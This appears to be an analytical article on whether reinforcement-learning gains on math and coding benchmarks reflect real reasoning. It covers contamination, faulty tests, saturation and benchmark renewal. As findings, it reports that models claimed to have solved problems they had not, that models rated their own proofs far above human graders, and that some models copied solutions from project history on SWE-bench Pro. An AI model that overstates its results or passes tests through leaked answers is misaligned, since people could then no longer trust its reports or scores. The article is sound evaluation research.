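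In the third test, Gemini rewrote problems so that each included a false mathematical premise that the model had to reason from. One problem put addition and subtraction before multiplication and division and asked for the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under that rule, the top is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the bottom is −2, so the answer is 3. The model followed the usual order and answered 1. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the altered ones, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

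The larger model did apply the false rule in two out of five problems, so the figures don't support Chen and colleagues' claim to have definitive evidence that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning. They also tested only trained models. Without the untrained model's score on the altered problems, we can't tell whether reinforcement learning made the model more likely to ignore the rule, made it less likely to, or had no effect.

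### Harder versions, combinations and new strategies

*OMEGA*, a benchmark by Sun, Hu and colleagues, has a cleaner design, in which programs write the problems. Each of its 40 templates generates many variants of one kind of problem and computes the answers, so the researchers can control how the test problems differ from the training problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems per setting, then tested it on new problems of the same kind and on problems that differed from the training set in three ways.

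The smallest change from the training problems was a harder version of the same problem, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practising on an 8-sided one. *OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025), a summary of the project by one of its researchers, reports that scores rose by an average of 38 points on familiar problems and 19 on moderately harder ones. Results were best on logic puzzles, where scores rose from 30% to 91% on familiar problems and reached 83% on harder ones. In geometry, scores rose by 31 points on familiar problems and 8 on harder ones.

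The improvement stopped at some level of difficulty. For finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, accuracy at the hardest level stayed at 3%, whether the model had practised on the two easiest levels or the four easiest. Harder problems in this task differ only in having longer answers. The model may have known the method and made an arithmetic mistake, so this failure is better evidence of trouble with long calculations than of not knowing what to do.

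For combinations, the model practised two skills separately and then met problems that needed both. One pair was finding common divisors of integers and finding roots of polynomials, and the combined problem asked for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Sun and colleagues found that training clearly improved the separate skills, for example raising accuracy on rotated polygons from 13% to 69%. Training typically added less than 6 points on the combined problems.

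They take this as a failure to integrate skills. That may be right, but accuracy on one of the separate skills, matching patterns of letters, was only 16% after training. If a problem needs that skill and another that works 69% of the time, a model with no trouble combining them would still succeed only about 11% of the time. The combined scores are better evidence about integration when the model is strong at both skills separately.

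The last departure was a problem that looked familiar but needed a different method. In training, the model counted the five-letter words it could make from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it could do by working through cases. The test problem was to count the words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. Working through cases is infeasible for a general n, but the answer follows from subtracting the impossible words from the total of 3ⁿ. Only the three words that repeat a single letter n times need more copies than are available, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

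Training did little for these problems, and scores afterwards were often zero. One setting improved by 10 points, but the researchers read the solutions and found that the model had used the old method on variants easy enough to allow it. On matrix rank, training raised the score on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it by 30 points, from 70%, on problems that needed a different approach. This is the most worrying result in the study, because a test of only familiar problems would have shown the large gain and missed the loss.

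It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary RLVR. A thousand problems from one or two templates is very narrow training, and a model rewarded for one method a thousand times is likely to keep using it. The training sets behind the AIME results, by contrast, hold tens of thousands of problems on mixed topics. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model may need to meet varied strategies in pre-training or SFT before it can change method. *OMEGA* does show that the same training can give a model large, real gains on new problems of a familiar kind but none on problems of a new kind.

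### Right answers and weak proofs

AIME scoring also resembles the training reward because both depend on the final answer and not the argument. A model that works out the first few cases and extrapolates the pattern will often be right, and neither the training nor the contest penalises it for leaving out the proof.

In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of the problems' release. Students qualify for the USAMO partly through the AIME. The USAMO has six problems, each worth 7 points and requiring a full proof. Each model tried each problem four times, and experienced competitors graded the results. The team later added newer models, for a total of eleven.

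Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. OpenAI's o3-mini, despite its high score on AIME 2025, averaged 0.9 points out of 42. The best score was 12.6, from a version of DeepSeek-R1 released two months after the olympiad. Among models available before the problems became public, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than trivially, with 10.3.

The USAMO is harder than the AIME, so the low scores partly reflect difficulty. The models' mistakes are better evidence of how the form of the test affected them. Petrov and colleagues saw models assert that patterns from small cases held in general, dismiss essential steps as trivial, and almost always claim to have solved the problem. Many models boxed a final answer when the problem had not asked for one. On one problem, Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that the solutions were all the even numbers, but then reasoned that it should give a single integer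 and boxed 2.

The researchers attribute the boxing habit to methods such as GRPO, which need an answer that a program can find. This explanation fits how the training works, but they did not test any model before and after that training, and SFT on boxed solutions could teach the same habit.

Proof scores have since risen steeply. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with written proofs, far more than any model that Balunovic and colleagues tested on the same contest. On the March 2026 USAMO, according to the website Enterprise DNA, MathArena measured 95.24% for GPT-5.4 and 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three AI models graded the proofs this time. That would have been a serious problem a year earlier, when o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points and the human judges gave them 0.9. But the 2026 graders gave Claude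 Opus 4.6 only 47%, so they were not passing everything. Dekoninck and colleagues have since retired that olympiad as a benchmark, citing saturation and possible contamination.

The weakness of 2025 was therefore not a permanent limit of models trained with reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who credits "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computing time per problem. Practice on final answers may have carried over to proofs, or developers may have begun to reward proofs directly, which would have made them another familiar kind of problem. Outsiders cannot tell which happened from the scores.

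### Practising on questions from the same source

Even a benchmark with new questions every month can become familiar to a model trained on older questions from the same process. Dekoninck and colleagues on the MathArena team tried this on their own tests. They ran their question-writing software on older research papers and obtained almost 6,000 questions with checkable answers. They then had a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, answer the questions and fine-tuned the small Qwen3.5-2B on its responses.

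On questions from April and May 2026, the small model's score rose by 2.8 points on ArXivMath, in which models must give results from recent papers, and by 10.6 points on a version of BrokenArXiv in which models judge whether statements are true or false. Its reasoning also became much shorter. The model was trained with SFT, so these results are not direct evidence about reinforcement learning, but a developer could use the same questions for RLVR.

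The ArXivMath gain is tiny. The monthly editions of that period averaged about 33 questions, so 2.8 points comes to roughly two questions. The BrokenArXiv gain is large enough to need an explanation. The software made the false statements of that period by altering true ones from papers' abstracts, and a model that has seen thousands of such alterations may learn to recognise them without understanding the mathematics. Or it may have become more careful about false claims in general. Testing it on false statements from a different source would distinguish between these explanations.

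### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems seem to avoid all this, because no solution exists for a model to memorise. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a large-scale test from October 2026, in which OpenAI gave about 4,000 open problems to an internal model and published results on 372. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 (about 230, or 6% of all the problems it tried) and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI supplied a complete proof in the proof-checking language Lean for 42% of the results, and has withdrawn three others.

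Brute-force search does not explain these results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent, and Leech and colleagues put the average computing time at about three hours of OpenAI's ordinary ChatGPT Pro service. The model could not have memorised the answers either, provided the problems really were open.

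That condition needs checking one problem at a time. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. Within days Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in print, as Mentat's *The redemption proof* recounts. Parts of a solution can be in print too. *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) reports that after OpenAI released ten more proofs in August 2026, two mathematicians recognised their own uncited arguments in them. A date check would miss both cases, since mathematicians call a problem open when they know of no published solution, and the model may have been trained on more of the literature than they have read.

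An open problem can also be familiar in kind. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* introduces a benchmark of unsolved problems and predates the October results. It judges that even the most impressive AI contributions until then had applied known techniques. In *OMEGA*'s terms, they were harder versions or new combinations. Still, combining known techniques to settle a question that specialists could not is far beyond what Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct managed after 1,000 practice problems, and it shows that the limits Sun and colleagues found do not hold for every model.

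Epoch AI also argues that a few successes are hard to interpret without a denominator, which a fixed list of problems supplies. The August proofs had no denominator. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI had put the cost at under $2,000 per solution but had not disclosed how many attempts failed. The October release was better in this respect, but its 9% rate of results still depends heavily on which problems the company chose. Leech and colleagues report a much higher rate, 45%, from an earlier OpenAI announcement.

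None of these figures isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of the model's training to 28 August 2026, but that date does not show how the model was trained. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objects that the company disclosed nothing about the model's design, training data or post-training, and that the results might come from clever use of Lean and synthetic data, with no benefit outside mathematics. If OpenAI had trained the model on many thousands of artificial research problems, open problems would resemble its training problems, much as a new AIME resembles the old ones on which another model was trained.

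To measure how much reinforcement learning contributed, OpenAI would have to give the same 4,000 problems to the model from before that stage, with the same prompts and computing time, and count the solutions. Lean could check many of the proofs without human graders. Outsiders can't run this comparison, but they could run a smaller one. In the August 2026 edition of ArXivMath, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had just settled an open problem, so each answer has a publication date. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are public, scored 64.9% on that edition. If a developer publishes a model's weights from both before and after reinforcement learning, anyone could run both versions on those 25 questions, though with so few questions only a large gain would be distinguishable from chance.

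## How long a new benchmark stays useful

A new benchmark soon predates the latest models. AIME 2025 is newer than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but older than any model a company starts training today. Once the organisers publish the problems, contestants post solutions, other people copy both into collections, and developers train on the collections, sometimes without knowing everything in them. Even groups that keep an old starting model lose some protection, because they compare training methods by their AIME 2025 scores, and the methods that catch on will partly be those that happen to suit the benchmark's 30 problems.

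A benchmark can also become too easy. If a model solves 29 of 30 problems before training, further training can raise its score by at most 3.3 points. A benchmark becomes too easy for some models before others. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 5.3% on AIME 2026 before training in the Seirênes experiments.

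### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of a benchmark going out of date comes from programming. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model gets a bug report or feature request and the project's code from before programmers dealt with it. It changes the code without seeing the tests, and passes only if the new behaviour works and nothing else breaks. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks selected from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed independently by three experts.

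OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test that used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about every task, over 15 turns, for details that could have come only from training. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced a fix to the username check in Django, a web framework, including the exact pattern and line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

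OpenAI also had engineers audit the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. One task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that gave the function another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.

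Faulty tests increase the advantage of having trained on the original fix, because they can require a hidden name that a capable programmer can't guess but a model may have memorised. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on a 500-task test. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning included a recollection that Django had added it around version 4.1.

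The faults may also explain why progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%.

OpenAI gives examples of memorised fixes but doesn't estimate how many points they added to any model's score. GPT-5 had the correct fixes while it questioned the models, so it could have given hints, although a second model checked the worst cases for them. The closest thing to a control is SWE-bench Pro, a newer test from Scale AI. The same questioning found fewer and milder leaks on that test, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

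OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* quotes the retraction. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had found some models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The older test still exists, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

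### MathArena's monthly editions

MathArena replaces its tests as they age. By late 2026 the team had retired its contest benchmarks, including AIME 2026, HMMT February 2026 and the proof contests. It had also retired Apex, a set of 12 problems it chose in August 2025 because four leading models failed them on every attempt. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, solved 80% of them. Late in the selection process, Apex had 24 problems, but half turned out to be faulty. Selecting problems that good models fail also selects faulty ones, as in OpenAI's audit.

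Dekoninck and colleagues still consider AIME and HMMT useful for testing smaller models and new training methods, which covers most academic work on RLVR. For the strongest models, they rely on research questions such as those in ArXivMath. They retire each monthly edition of ArXivMath after three months, and an edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human review.

Until August 2026, the team built each edition in four steps:

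1. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the abstracts of the month's papers. Where an abstract stated a result with a single checkable answer, it wrote a question, producing about 200 a month.
2. The same model checked the questions against the full papers. It added missing conditions and discarded questions that made no sense without the paper or whose answers followed from earlier work. It also discarded papers that mentioned using AI, and checked that the authors had published in the field before.
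3. A member of the team reviewed what remained and removed anything doubtful, which left around 30 questions.
4. After the models had answered, the team looked again for ambiguities that the answers had exposed. It seldom changed a question at this point, because a change could favour models that had already seen it.

One question from the December 2025 papers concerns networks of one-way links in which no point has more than four links. The models had to find what share of the points one may have to remove to break every loop. The answer is 3/7, but 89.6% of their attempts gave 2/5, which Gemini 3 Flash often credited to a 1988 proof that does not exist. Familiar material did not help the models on this question. The test still accepts lucky answers, and none of the correct responses proved that removing 3/7 of the points is always enough.

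In August 2026 the team switched from a pipeline that started from each paper's abstract to one based on the paper's source. The team also replaced the program that checked answers with a language model. The next three editions had 57, 53 and 47 questions.

Scores from before and after such a revision are hard to compare, because the question writer affects the difficulty. Dekoninck and colleagues had three models write 65 questions each from the September papers. Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% on the questions by GPT-6.1 Sol but only 51.5% on the questions it wrote itself. Nobody had reviewed these questions, so some of Gemini's may have been faulty. The four tested models ranked in the same order on all three sets, so the ranking is more dependable than the scores.

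The team accepts that its ban on internet access makes the test less realistic, because mathematicians who use these models usually let them search.

The rules of a test can also go out of date. MathArena's limit of 20 code runs per Project Euler puzzle was plenty for the models of September 2025, but a few months later some open models were regularly approaching it. Increasing the limit to 200 raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 25% to 50%. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to use its tools more often, an old limit like this can hide much of the gain.

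### Scores before and after a model's release

MathArena states that scores from before and after a model's release are "almost always very consistent", but includes no table comparing the two periods. If well supported, the statement would suggest that being public for a few months does a benchmark little harm. The closest figures to such a comparison are percentage scores on the three editions since the revision, derived from the confidence intervals that Dekoninck and colleagues publish.

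| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5 | 87.7 | 83.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 64.2 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 17 October version | 43.9 | 45.3 | 38.3 |

Four of the five models stayed within about 7 points across the three months, which is no more than chance would produce on tests of this size. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell by 18.4 points in October, roughly twice the standard error of the difference. With five models, one drop of that size could still be luck. The other four also scored slightly lower in October than in September, so October's questions may have been a little harder. A leak of the earlier papers is less likely, because Kimi fell by only 5.5 points on BrokenArXiv, which draws on papers from the same months.

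The DeepSeek model's version label suggests a release on 17 October, when the August and September papers were already public. Its score fell by 7.0 points on the October papers. A leak would produce a drop, but this one is less than one standard error.

Consistent scores would be weak evidence in any case, because most models tested on a recent edition had little chance to train on it, even if it was public when they were released. The team retires an edition after three months, and a model's training data often end well over three months before its release (11 months for GPT-5, reportedly). A better test would give the editions from early 2026, along with new questions from the same pipeline, to models released a year later.

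EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, still packages four of those early editions as a fixed benchmark of 103 problems, so developers can still choose between models using questions that MathArena has retired. It also dates the source papers from December 2024 to March 2025, apparently a year too early. This mistake would make testers reject some models that are older than the questions, which is safer than accepting models that are newer.

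Monthly renewal keeps the questions new, but they can still be too easy for a strong model. GPT-6.1 Sol missed only two of the 57 August questions, so a further round of reinforcement learning could have raised its score on that edition by at most 3.5 percentage points. The questions can also be too hard. A group training a small model that can solve almost none of them may do better to wait for the next AIME in February.

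### Generated problems and dated software tasks

Programs like those used for RandomCalculation and *OMEGA* can easily generate thousands of new problems, so sampling error is much smaller than on a 30-problem contest. But anyone who has such a program can train on its output, and *OMEGA* showed how much training on a template improves a model's performance on new problems from that template. Such a test stays useful only if developers keep its templates out of their training.

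For software, SWE-rebench keeps collecting new GitHub issues and records their dates, so testers can choose tasks newer than a model, as they do with LiveCodeBench. Choosing newer tasks protects against memorised fixes, but the tests can still be faulty. Each faulty task in SWE-bench Verified had passed a review by three experts, and reviewers cannot check every task in an automatic collection that closely.

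Faulty tasks also distort the comparison of gains on old and new tests. Suppose 16% of the tasks in each test are impossible without inside knowledge, about the share that OpenAI's audit implies, and training raises the score on sound tasks by 10 points. On the new test, the model still can't solve the faulty tasks, so the measured gain is 8.4 points. On the old test, training may also make the model better at producing fixes it remembers, which adds to the gain. The difference between the two gains would then depend on the faulty tasks as well as the leak.

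### Unpublished problems

First Proof, a project run by a team of mathematicians, asks researchers for problems they have solved but not yet published. Its second batch, in June 2026, had ten problems from a wide range of fields. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade the proofs. They accepted a proof if a journal would have asked only for minor revisions. Some answers were borderline, so the scores are ranges.

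In a February pilot, companies' internal systems had done far better than their public models. The organisers therefore restricted the second batch to publicly available models, which makes the results easier for others to check. OpenAI and three academic groups took part. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five problems. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, built around the same model, solved six or seven. The two extra problems came from letting the model consult others, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck, rather than from further training.

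Each batch can be used only once as an unpublished test. Ten problems are also too few to measure a training gain, because the standard error at 50% accuracy is about 16 percentage points. Human grading is hard to scale, and Lauren Williams, a member of the team, calls the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task".

Some contests give testers early access instead. In late 2025, the organisers of two university contests, the Putnam and the Miklós Schweitzer, gave MathArena their problems at the time of the competition and graded the models' proofs alongside the students'. The Schweitzer jury did not know that some entries came from AI. Such marking requires little from the testers, but it depends on the organisers' goodwill.

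### What secrecy protects

A private test avoids the need to write new problems all the time. OpenAI now favours this approach and cites GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. But Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found no sign that private tests last longer. They studied 60 language-model benchmarks and measured how hard it had become to tell the best models apart:

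R = (best score − fifth-best score) / (standard error of that difference)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 when the top five scores are too close to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues classed 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

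These shares depend heavily on one choice. To stop very large tests from dominating, the researchers used the square root of the number of questions when they calculated the standard error, so a 500-question test counts as about 22 questions. If the best model scores 80% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 75%, the index is 0.85, which counts as highly saturated. With all 500 questions, it would be 0.03. When the researchers used the full question counts, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band out of five. The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a test that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck.

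The comparison of private and public tests is weaker still, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. An earlier version of the paper by Akhtar and colleagues counts eight and reaches the same conclusion, but both numbers are too small to show that secrecy makes no difference. Saturation is also a separate problem from contamination. Models can improve until they can all answer a test's questions, even if the questions are secret. Secrecy is meant to stop models from scoring well by memory, which the index does not measure.

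To test a hosted model, the owner of a private test must send the questions to the company that runs the model and trust it not to keep them. Running the model from downloaded weights avoids this problem, but outsiders still can't audit the questions for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified.

While its questions are new, a public test can rank models similarly to a private one. Dekoninck and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between results on MathArena and those on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI keeps largely private. That supports using the cheaper public test to rank models, but it is little evidence of whether either test can detect a gain of a few points.

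A benchmark used to measure a gain from reinforcement learning needs to stay secret only until the starting and trained weights are both final. The tester can then run both models and publish the problems with every answer. Others can check the problems and repeat the comparison on the same weights for as long as they like, although the next model will need a new test.
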